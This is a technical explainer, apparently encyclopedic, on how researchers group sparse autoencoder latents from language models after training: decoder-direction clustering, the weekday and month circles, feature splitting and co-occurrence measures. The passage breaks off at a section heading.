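# Grouping sparse autoencoder latents after training: clusters, feature families, meta-autoencoders and supernodes

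## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and why group latents after training?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to describe that activity as a sum of a few recurring parts called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script. Others capture only a piece of something the network represents, and the other pieces are scattered among tens of thousands of latents. Researchers therefore group latents after training. They compare the latents' directions, count which ones fire together, train a second autoencoder on the first, or read a diagram of one computation and merge the nodes that seem to play the same role. Researchers still dispute how much the resulting groups reflect the network and how much they reflect the method or the person applying it.

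### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 numbers. A single unit of a network, or neuron, can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

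The usual explanation is superposition, the name that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave to a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the simplest case, two features share one dimension, with one pushing the activation in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction. If they rarely occur together, the sign of the activation shows which one is present. When they do occur together, they partly cancel, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that recovering the features well depends heavily on the decoder. As two features that share a dimension become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

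An SAE is an attempt to read such features back without knowing them in advance. Its encoder subtracts a constant offset b from the activation vector x, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias, and replaces every negative result with zero (an operation known as ReLU). Out comes a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, f_m, one for each latent. The decoder holds one vector dᵢ per latent, its decoder direction, and adds these vectors in proportion to the strengths:

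x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The squared distance measures how far the sum is from the original. The other term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the total strength, and it keeps most latents at exactly zero on any given token. Decoder directions have length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors huge. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

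An SAE's decoder gives each latent a single direction, scaled by how active the latent is. This assumes a feature that is either absent or present to some degree. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, pointed out that the "linear representation hypothesis" behind SAEs had combined two claims, that an activation is a sparse sum of features and that each feature lies along a single line. They kept the first claim but dropped the second, arguing that a feature may need two or more dimensions, as the days of the week do when a model arranges them in a circle.

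### How many latents does a circle take?

Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n latents whose decoder directions are evenly spaced around it. Only one latent can be active at a time. The SAE best reconstructs a point at an angle θ from the nearest direction by activating that latent with strength cos θ. The remaining error is perpendicular to the latent's direction and has length sin θ, so the squared error is sin²θ. Neighbouring directions are 2π/n apart, so a point is at most π/n from the nearest one, and the worst squared error is sin²(π/n). With 4 latents this is 0.50, half the point's squared length. With 8 it is 0.15, and with 24 it is 0.017. From there on, doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero.

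With two latents active at once, an SAE needs only four directions (up, down, left and right) to represent any point on the circle exactly. Each point is a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions, with none of the negative strengths that an SAE rules out. But the penalty favours using one latent from a very large number. The penalty for the exact sum is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, with θ now measured from a fixed axis, and this averages 4/π, or about 1.27, around the circle. The penalty for reproducing the same point with one latent is close to 1. Engels and colleagues made this argument using a penalty on the number of active latents, which is two for the sum and one for the single latent, and concluded that an SAE would probably learn many directions for such a feature.

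Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) formalized this reasoning as theorems in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature's values fill out some region of directions in a d-dimensional subspace, and at most k latents can be active, with k smaller than d, then the number of directions an SAE needs to keep the length of the error below ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k). This rate is 1/ε for the circle, as in the example above, and 1/ε⁵ for a six-dimensional feature with one active latent. The bound allows negative activations, so an SAE whose latents can only activate positively may need even more directions.

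They also proved that adding a direction can lower the L1 loss even when the existing axes already span the feature. The penalty makes the optimal strengths too small by λ along each axis. In two dimensions, the resulting error points along a diagonal and has length λ√2, so a latent on that diagonal initially reduces the error faster than it adds penalty. The proof assumes optimal strengths for every input, which a trained encoder may not find, and it does not extend to TopK.

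In an SAE trained on Mistral-7B, an open language model, they selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most supplied only 28% of the set's activation on those words. An analyst who examined any one of the 77 would see little of how the model represents months, although selecting latents by the words they respond to does not establish that all of them lie on one circle.

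### Does tiling crowd out rare features?

Researchers call a smooth low-dimensional shape such as this circle a manifold, and say that latents tile it when many of them each cover a small part. Latents used for tiling are unavailable for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked when an SAE would keep tiling common manifolds at the expense of rare features.

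Their model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The expected loss is then a sum of terms pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains on it. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features to minimize this sum. For a feature that is either on or off, one latent lowers the loss from 1 to λ and a second doesn't lower it further, so the best SAE gives one latent to each of the N most common features. For a manifold, additional latents may keep lowering the loss, and the next one may reduce the total loss more there than on a feature the SAE has not yet covered.

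The number of features an SAE discovers as it grows depends on two exponents, α and β. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents allocated to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the number of features discovered per latent falls towards zero. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation with α at 0.5, in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-off features. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered 3 million features. They calculated the best allocation of latents and did not train an SAE of that size.

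Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial shapes. On the unit circle, the loss kept falling slightly through dozens of latents. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, it kept falling through at least 10,000 latents, and for dimensions 6 to 8 the measured β was roughly 0.05, low enough to cause the problem they worried about. When they varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off after about 2d latents, two for each axis of a d-dimensional feature. This is probably because the encoder's threshold is fixed, so a latent that fires on a narrow arc at radius 1 fires on a wider one at radius 2 and cannot stay within one tile. They consider this variation in intensity more realistic, and they call the result probably the strongest argument against their worry.

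The paper reaches no conclusion about real SAEs because α and β are unknown for real networks. It tries to estimate α from two SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. When the latents are sorted by how often they fire, their firing rates fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which the paper interprets as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by the paper's own formula the exponent is 1+α, so these values would make α negative, outside the range the model covers. The estimate is therefore unreliable, and the paper also warns that tiling would distort the firing rates.

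Comparing the latents' decoder directions is a more direct check, since crowded tiles should have nearly parallel directions. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues did not find a large share of latents with a very close neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour (the cosine of the angle between the two directions) exceeded 0.97. In the one SAE they inspected, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired across more than 250 million tokens. In an SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents did have very close neighbours, but duplicate latents would produce the same pattern.

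Later work suggests that manifolds do affect real SAEs. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that, in both models it examined, the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how quickly reconstruction improves with SAE size at that layer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and found that SAEs mix latents that serve as shared axes for a manifold with latents that each cover a small region of it, which they call dilution. Shi and colleagues report that five SAE designs on the same model levelled off only when the number of latents was far above each manifold's dimension, which is hard to reconcile with the clear plateau in the toy experiments. Crowding-out would require such surplus latents, but they do not by themselves show that any rare feature is missing.

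### Feature splitting

Latents also multiply when a feature has no obvious circular structure. As Bricken and colleagues enlarged their SAE from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, went from one to three to many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to strings that decode into ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used the term feature splitting for cases where a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Latents could both split and merge from one SAE size to the next, so they did not form a neat tree.

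In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) devised a way to detect a split. They trained a simple classifier to recognise words beginning with a given letter from the activity of k latents, then looked for a jump in accuracy when the classifier could use one more latent. In their example, a Gemma Scope SAE, going from one latent to two sharply improved the classifier for "L" but hardly improved the one for "N", so only "L" had split.

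Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network holds many similar features in close directions, and that a small SAE merges them. As support, they observed that the narrower latents differ in their effects as well as in when they fire. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of "denominator" and "remainder", while the narrower machine-learning latent that split from it raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier".

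But the training objective can produce splits on its own. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, where the points formed two round clouds in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents reached a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise argues from theory that dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, necessarily splits hierarchies. A split is therefore weak evidence about the network until someone shows that the narrower latents do different things inside it.

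When an SAE splits a general concept into specific latents, it can lose the general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE that has a separate latent for each punctuation mark but none for "punctuation mark", which may be the concept the model uses. One remedy is to build groups into training, as that paper and Dalili and Mahdavi both do. But many SAEs already exist, and training them took a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues report that Gemma Scope alone took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping after training unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things, but they still call it the best option until better designs arrive.

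### Four reasons for putting latents together

Latents can belong together in at least four senses. One is that they span a single multidimensional feature. The geometric test for this is whether the group's combined output traces a shape, such as a circle, that cannot be split into simpler independent pieces.

Another kind of group contains a latent for a general concept and latents for its special cases. The claim is that the narrow latents fire on subsets of the cases where the broad one fires. For example, a broad latent fires on base64 text and a narrow one fires on the digits within it.

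Latents may also share component parts. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a toy case with two on-off features, A and B. An SAE can learn one latent for each feature and activate both when both features occur. Or it can learn three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B", with at most one active at a time. The three-latent version is sparser, so a sparsity penalty can favour it. In that version, the direction for "A and B" combines the other two directions. The "A and B" latent therefore belongs with each of the other two, but a method that assigns every latent to a single group cannot record this.

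Finally, latents may have the same role on one prompt. Analysts who trace how a model arrived at a particular answer merge such latents into a supernode. This grouping describes only that computation, and the same latents may have different roles on another prompt.

A group that qualifies on one of these grounds can fail on the others. A Monday latent and a Thursday latent may be tiles of the same circle, but neither is a special case of the other. Latents for digits and letters in base64 fall under one concept, but no continuous path connects them. Latents for "A alone" and "A and B" share a component but never fire together. Two latents that push a model towards the same word on one prompt may have unrelated directions and respond to unrelated text elsewhere.

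Bricken and colleagues matched latents between SAEs for two separately trained models. For the pair that responds to Arabic script, the correlation in firing was 0.91, but the correlation in effect on the next word was only 0.23. They attributed much of the difference to noise in words that were improbable anyway, and a measure weighted by the words that actually came next agreed far better with the firing. Their models had a single layer, so a latent acted almost directly on the output. Deeper models leave more room for latents that fire alike to be used differently.

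## Can similar decoder directions reveal a multidimensional feature?

When an SAE spreads a circular feature over many latents, neighbouring latents on the circle should have similar decoder directions. Engels and colleagues used this expectation to search for multidimensional features without specifying any concept to look for. They grouped SAE latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, then checked whether a group formed a shape that needs two dimensions. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, and the weekday circle has become the standard example of a multidimensional feature.

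### From directions to a picture

The search starts with the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the simplest version, the analyst builds a graph in which every latent is a point and an edge joins two latents if their similarity is at least a threshold T. The clusters are the graph's connected components, sets of latents in which a path of edges leads from any member to any other. Two latents in the same cluster can have dissimilar decoder directions, as long as a chain of similar latents connects them.

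The next step is to see what the cluster contributes to the reconstruction. Engels and colleagues ran activations through the SAE and set every latent outside the cluster C to zero, which leaves

x̂_C = the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the latents i in C

They skipped tokens on which no latent in C fired. Each remaining token gives one point in a cloud. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies next most, and so on. The analyst can plot the cloud along two of these directions at a time and look for a circle, or run a numerical test on it.

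Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. Each point lay on one of two circles, in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, and their SAE had 64 latents. The clustering separated the latents exactly by plane, and the reconstructions recovered both circles almost perfectly. This was an easy case because no point combined the two circles and the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

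For GPT-2 Small, they applied spectral clustering to a public SAE for layer 7 with about 25,000 latents. This method builds a matrix from the similarities, uses its eigenvectors to place similar latents near each other, and then splits them into a chosen number of groups, in this case 1,000. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own SAEs. The one for layer 8 had 65,536 latents, which made spectral clustering difficult, so they linked each latent to its two most similar latents, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected component as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters of between 2 and 1,000 latents.

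### What makes a feature irreducible?

Any two latents with different directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional cloud may just be two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature **f** reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in either of two ways.

It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place, which occur together but, on their account, vary independently. (Real places are unevenly spread over the globe, so in practice the independence would only be approximate.)

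It is a mixture if some of the probability lies on a lower-dimensional piece that doesn't overlap with the rest:

p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)p(a, b)

Here w is between 0 and 1, δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, and the p after the plus sign is the distribution of the remaining cases. Dog breed is an example if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is present at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

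Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two measures of degree. The separability index is

S(**f**) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum runs over all rotations and I is the mutual information, the amount that knowing a reveals about b. It is zero for independent parts. A high S means that no choice of axes makes the coordinates close to independent. To estimate it for a two-dimensional cloud, they tried 1,000 angles, sorted the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and computed the mutual information from the counts.

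The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(**f**) = max over **v** and c of P( |**v**·**f** + c| < ε √E[(**v**·**f** + c)²] )

In two dimensions, the direction **v** and the shift c define a line, and the points that meet the condition lie in a thin band around it. The half-width of the band is ε times the root-mean-square distance of all points from the line. M is the largest share of points that any such band can hold, so a high M suggests a mixture. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and used gradient descent to search for the band with the most points.

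A round Gaussian cloud and a uniform circle show why the method needs both indices. The fullest band holds only about 8% of the points in the cloud, compared with about 22% on the circle, where the band lies along the edge. Ranking by M alone would therefore put the cloud above the circle. Ranking by S puts the circle first. S is zero for the cloud because its coordinates are independent, whereas on the circle one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, whatever the rotation.

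Both indices measure how the points are distributed, not what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues also gave a definition based on interventions. Under it, a subspace represents something on a set of prompts if swapping its contents between two prompts always swaps the answers, and it is reducible if it divides into smaller subspaces that separately have the same effect. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a particular set of prompts, which would rule out an open-ended search.

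### What the search found, and who found it

Engels and colleagues looked at plots for about 500 of the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and found three in which the values ran in order around a circle: days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they looked at about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found days and months again, but no other cluster that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. The Mistral circles also contain words that fall between the days or months, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

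The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks intensity, which appears in the plots as the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest the whole cloud of points is better described as a cone.

They then computed both indices for every cluster in GPT-2, averaging over up to four planes (components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on). The days cluster ranked 9th out of 1,000 by S times (1 − M), the years 15th and the months 28th. When they instead ranked the clusters on each index separately and took the better of the two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

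Clustering, reconstruction and scoring run automatically, without reference to calendars. People chose the threshold or the number of clusters, which plots to open and which components to display, and judged which shapes meant something. Engels and colleagues had also identified the three circles by eye before scoring them, so the ranks show that the indices match a human observer's judgement of these clusters. Someone working down the list from the top would have had to examine and dismiss eight clusters before reaching the days of the week. A calendar is also unusually easy to recognise, because the colours of the plotted tokens follow a familiar order.

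Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to understand some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find.

### Do the models use these circles?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving them calendar arithmetic, such as completing "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about the same as guessing, so the task cannot show whether GPT-2 uses its circles.

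In the other two models, they intervened on the token that names the starting day or month. They reduced its activation to five principal components and fitted a linear map, called a probe, from these to each day's place on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything else to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day could affect the answer. They measured the logit (the model's raw score) of the original answer minus the logit of the answer for the substituted day. A negative difference means that the answer for the substituted day scored higher.

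In early layers, changing only the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 5 of Mistral, the experiment also tested points inside and outside the circle, and the angle largely determined the answer. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the information to the final token. Because the experiment averaged out everything else, it shows that the circle is enough to steer the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

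These circles came from a probe fitted with day labels, so they are weak evidence about the clustering. Engels and colleagues tested the clustering directly with Mistral's weekday cluster. They took the plane of the cluster's second and third components at layer 8, fitted the probe inside it, and repeated the intervention. The average logit difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the cluster's plane gave −2.32 and the ordinary probe gave 0.03, so the plane found without labels transferred better than the one fitted to the task. This is the strongest evidence that a cluster of decoder directions can match something a model uses, but it covers one cluster in one model. The study did not cluster SAE latents for Llama 3 8B, so its Llama results are evidence only for circular representations.

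### A ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the weekday circle is continuous. In layer 30 of Mistral, adding "very early" before a day shifted its activation towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle can represent times between days.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that reading and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation around it at constant speed in layer 2. The model's later activity changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like spokes. Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL showed related patterns. When the activation was moved around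 the circle at layer 28, close to the output, the model's behaviour changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues argue that this explains why Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), who intervened there, saw smooth behaviour.

They reproduced the time-of-day shifts, but those for explicit clock times were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas moving it the same distance off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. This suggests that the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

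Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the circle's centre along one day's spoke instead of around towards the other day, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day looked widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and seven clusters remained.

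The scores of the weekday words themselves account for much, though not all, of the pattern in their sensitivity result, a weakness they acknowledge. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. The "weekend" point in Mistral's circle fits either view, since it could be an eighth state with its own word.

If the days are seven exact points on a circle, the formula for irreducibility, as written, classifies the feature as a mixture, because a line through any two of the points contains two-sevenths of the probability. The ε-mixture index would be 29%, not far from the 22% of a continuous circle, so a high score on the indices cannot establish that a feature is continuous. Adding more tiles also would not help an SAE, because seven latents can already reproduce all seven points.

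### How finely must the SAE split the circle?

If the decoder directions of n latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of cos(360°/n), so they become more similar as n grows.

At T = 0.5, the threshold used for Mistral, seven latents spaced evenly around the circle form one cluster. Neighbouring latents have a similarity of cos 51.4°, or 0.62, so each links to the next, and the chain connects even latents three steps apart, whose similarity is −0.90. Four latents at right angles are also enough to represent the whole circle, but their neighbouring similarities are 0, so none of them link. The clustering therefore finds the feature in one SAE and misses it in the other, although the network is the same.

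The dividing line is six latents at T = 0.5 and fourteen at T = 0.9. Spectral clustering does not help with the four-latent circle, because unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular. The four latents are no more similar to each other than to thousands of unrelated latents.

The cone shape may explain why the search succeeded anyway. Suppose all the decoder directions share a component, such as one for "calendar word", that accounts for a fraction s of each direction's squared length. Two latents separated by an angle Δ on the circle then have a similarity of s + (1 − s)cos Δ. If s is one half, neighbours among the four latents have a similarity of 0.5 and just stay connected. But a shared component can also link latents that don't form a circle. If s is above one half, latents pass the threshold even when the rest of their directions are unrelated.

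Engels and colleagues varied the threshold in Mistral and compared the clusters with the weekday cluster they had already chosen. All latents merged into one cluster at low thresholds, and each was alone at high thresholds. The weekday cluster appeared over a reasonably stable range between these extremes. Someone searching for an unknown feature would have no such cluster to compare against, and another feature might need a different threshold.

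Linking each latent only to its two nearest neighbours can also split a circle into separate clusters. If an SAE had three nearly identical latents for each day of the week, each latent would link only to the other two for its day, producing seven clusters of three. Engels and colleagues found that changing the number of neighbours made little difference to the actual weekday cluster.

### Do separate clusters occupy separate subspaces?

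Engels and colleagues also argued that the clusters' subspaces are approximately "T-orthogonal by construction", meaning that no direction in one has a cosine similarity much above T with any direction in another. They reasoned that two latents in different clusters must have a similarity below T, because otherwise an edge would have joined them. But a limit on the similarity between pairs of latents does not guarantee the same limit for other directions in the subspaces they span.

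Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular unit vectors in one cluster, and let u be a unit vector in another cluster with a similarity of 0.4 to each. Both similarities are below the threshold of 0.5, but the projection of u onto the plane of e₁ and e₂ has length √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57, which is above it. With six perpendicular directions instead of two, and the same similarity to each, the length is 0.98, so u lies almost entirely in the subspace those directions span, even though it is in a different cluster.

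A bound in the appendix to their own paper leads to the same conclusion. If all pairs of directions have similarities between −δ and δ, and each subspace has at most d dimensions, the similarity between the subspaces is at most δd/(1 − δd). This bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only when δd is below 0.5. For two-dimensional features, that requires a threshold below 0.25.

The threshold also treats opposite directions as unrelated. Two latents with a similarity of −1 lie on the same line, one covering its positive half and the other its negative half, but −1 is below any threshold in use. When a circle is finely split, the latents between two opposite directions connect them. A feature that varies along a single line has no such latents, so its two halves end up in different clusters.

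### Later searches of decoder directions

Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the GPT-2 and Mistral SAEs again to measure redundancy within the clusters. For each cluster of more than three latents, they divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance among their directions. The median ratio was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral. They read this as evidence that many latents share low-dimensional structure. The Mistral figure is weak support, however, because a cluster of unrelated directions would score between about 1.25 and 1.5. Seven latents evenly spaced on a circle would score 3.5, so most clusters are evidently not finely tiled circles.

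Results from other kinds of network are no more encouraging. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper on SAEs for text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages), reports no meaningful clustering among the decoder directions. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) mapped the latents of an ordinary SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1 by cosine similarity, and found structure within families, such as curve detectors, but no clear borders between families. In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity failed to recover three groups of latents they had identified in advance.

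Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change the autoencoder itself. Each latent multiplies two linear functions of the activation, so combinations of latents can describe curved surfaces directly. The two authors extracted subspaces from the weights alone, including one in which the first digits of years form an off-centre circle. Their method requires training a new autoencoder, so it cannot group the latents of an existing SAE.

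Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the existing SAE but replaced pairwise similarity with subspace clustering, which assigns each direction to the low-dimensional subspace that fits it best. Four perpendicular or opposite directions in one plane can then be grouped together. But this rule can't determine which axes belong to which feature. If two circles each have four latents at right angles, a plane formed from one axis of each circle fits its four latents just as well as the correct plane does. Choosing the correct plane requires information about when the latents fire.

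Levinson applied the method to an SAE for Gemma 2 9B and looked for simplexes, shapes such as triangles in which the corners would represent alternative states and the interior would represent degrees of belief between them. Thirteen clusters passed the screening. So did three of the random groups that Levinson made as a control, with the same sizes as the real clusters. Engels and colleagues did not report such a control. The main test was whether a token's position in the simplex predicted the model's next-word probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. It did for five of the thirteen clusters, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of the random groups.

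The comparison is less clear than these counts suggest because the groups differed in size. The three random groups had 17, 47 and 51 latents, while the real clusters had 4 to 26, and a larger group has more single latents that might beat the simplex. Levinson also steered the model towards particular corners of the simplex and had another language model judge whether the text changed as expected. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and the eight eligible real clusters between 0.12 and 0.42. Only one cluster passed the prediction test and also scored above every random group. It seems to track grammatical person, and it passed the prediction test only near the corners.

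## What do latents that fire together have in common?

A latent's decoder direction shows what it adds to the reconstruction, but not on which tokens. Two latents with perpendicular directions may still fire on the same tokens every time. Researchers therefore also group latents by co-occurrence, meaning that they are active on the same token or within the same stretch of text. Latents may co-occur because they represent parts of one thing, or because people who write about one subject tend to mention another.

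### Measuring how often two latents fire together

Suppose an analyst runs N tokens through a model and its SAE. Latent i fires on nᵢ tokens, latent j on nⱼ, and both on nᵢⱼ. If the two latents were independent, they would fire together on about nᵢnⱼ/N tokens. The raw count nᵢⱼ tends to be higher for latents that fire often, so researchers convert it into an affinity.

The table shows the usual measures for three pairs of latents on 10,000 tokens. In the half-overlapping pair, each latent fires 100 times, and 50 of those firings coincide. In the nested pair, the broader latent fires 1,000 times, and the narrower one fires 50 times, always on tokens where the broader one also fires. In the unrelated pair, each latent fires 1,000 times, and 100 of those firings coincide, which is the number expected by chance.

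| Measure | Formula | Half-overlapping pair | Nested pair | Unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ − nᵢⱼ) | 0.33 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Dice coefficient | 2nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) | 0.50 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| Overlap coefficient | nᵢⱼ / min(nᵢ, nⱼ) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Conditional probability, each way | nᵢⱼ / nⱼ and nᵢⱼ / nᵢ | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
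| Phi coefficient | (N nᵢⱼ − nᵢnⱼ) / √(nᵢnⱼ(N − nᵢ)(N − nⱼ)) | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | ln(N nᵢⱼ / (nᵢnⱼ)) | 3.91 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Normalised PMI | PMI / −ln(nᵢⱼ / N) | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. Because it doesn't correct for chance, it scores the unrelated pair slightly higher than the nested pair, even though the narrow latent in the nested pair never fires without the broad one. The Dice coefficient ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard, because it equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity.

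Phi is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, so it is zero for independent latents. But it also falls when one latent is much more common than the other. If two latents fire 50 and 1,000 times, their phi can be at most 0.21. An analyst who links pairs with a phi above 0.3 would never link these two, even if the rarer latent fires only when the common one does, as one would expect if it were a special case of the common one.

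The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities, and it gives the nested pair a perfect score. But it can also give unrelated latents a high score when one of them fires often. A latent that fires on half of all tokens has an overlap of about 0.5 with any rarer, unrelated latent, the same as the half-overlapping pair. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that a substantial fraction of SAE latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens.

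PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two latents fire together and how often they would by chance. The normalised version divides this by its largest possible value, so two latents that only ever fire together score 1. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared normalised PMI with the larger of the two conditional probabilities on a million pairs of latents. More pairs had a high conditional probability, which made it harder to choose a cutoff, so they mainly used normalised PMI.

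All of these measures are unreliable for rare latents. If two latents each fire twice in 10,000 tokens and coincide once, their Jaccard similarity is 0.33 and their phi is 0.50, about the same as for the half-overlapping pair, and their PMI is 7.82, twice that pair's. But these scores depend on a single token where both latents fire. Among 1,000 latents that each fire twice at random, about 200 pairs would coincide like this, and an SAE with 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measured phi in SAEs of that size for Gemma 2 9B on five million tokens, and warns that the sample left wide confidence intervals.

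Researchers still use different measures. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) divides the mutual information between two latents' firings by the geometric mean of their entropies. On this measure, the half-overlapping pair scores 0.32 and the nested pair scores 0.11. The paper keeps the top 1% of pairs and applies Leiden community detection, an algorithm that looks for sets of latents with many strong links to each other. Discarding sets of fewer than four latents leaves 814 clusters.

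### What counts as firing together?

An analyst must also decide how strongly a latent has to be active to count as firing, and how close two firings must be to count as together. The second choice can reverse a result. Suppose one latent responds to opening brackets in computer code and another to closing brackets. Each fires 20 times across the same ten passages, but they never fire on the same token. Their Jaccard similarity is 0 when counted by token and 1 when counted by passage.

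An SAE reconstructs each token's activation vector separately, so counting co-occurrence on single tokens is a natural way to find latents that jointly describe one vector. Counting over longer windows groups latents that the model uses in the same kind of text. The two largest early studies of co-occurrence chose different windows and found very different groups.

### Lobes of latents

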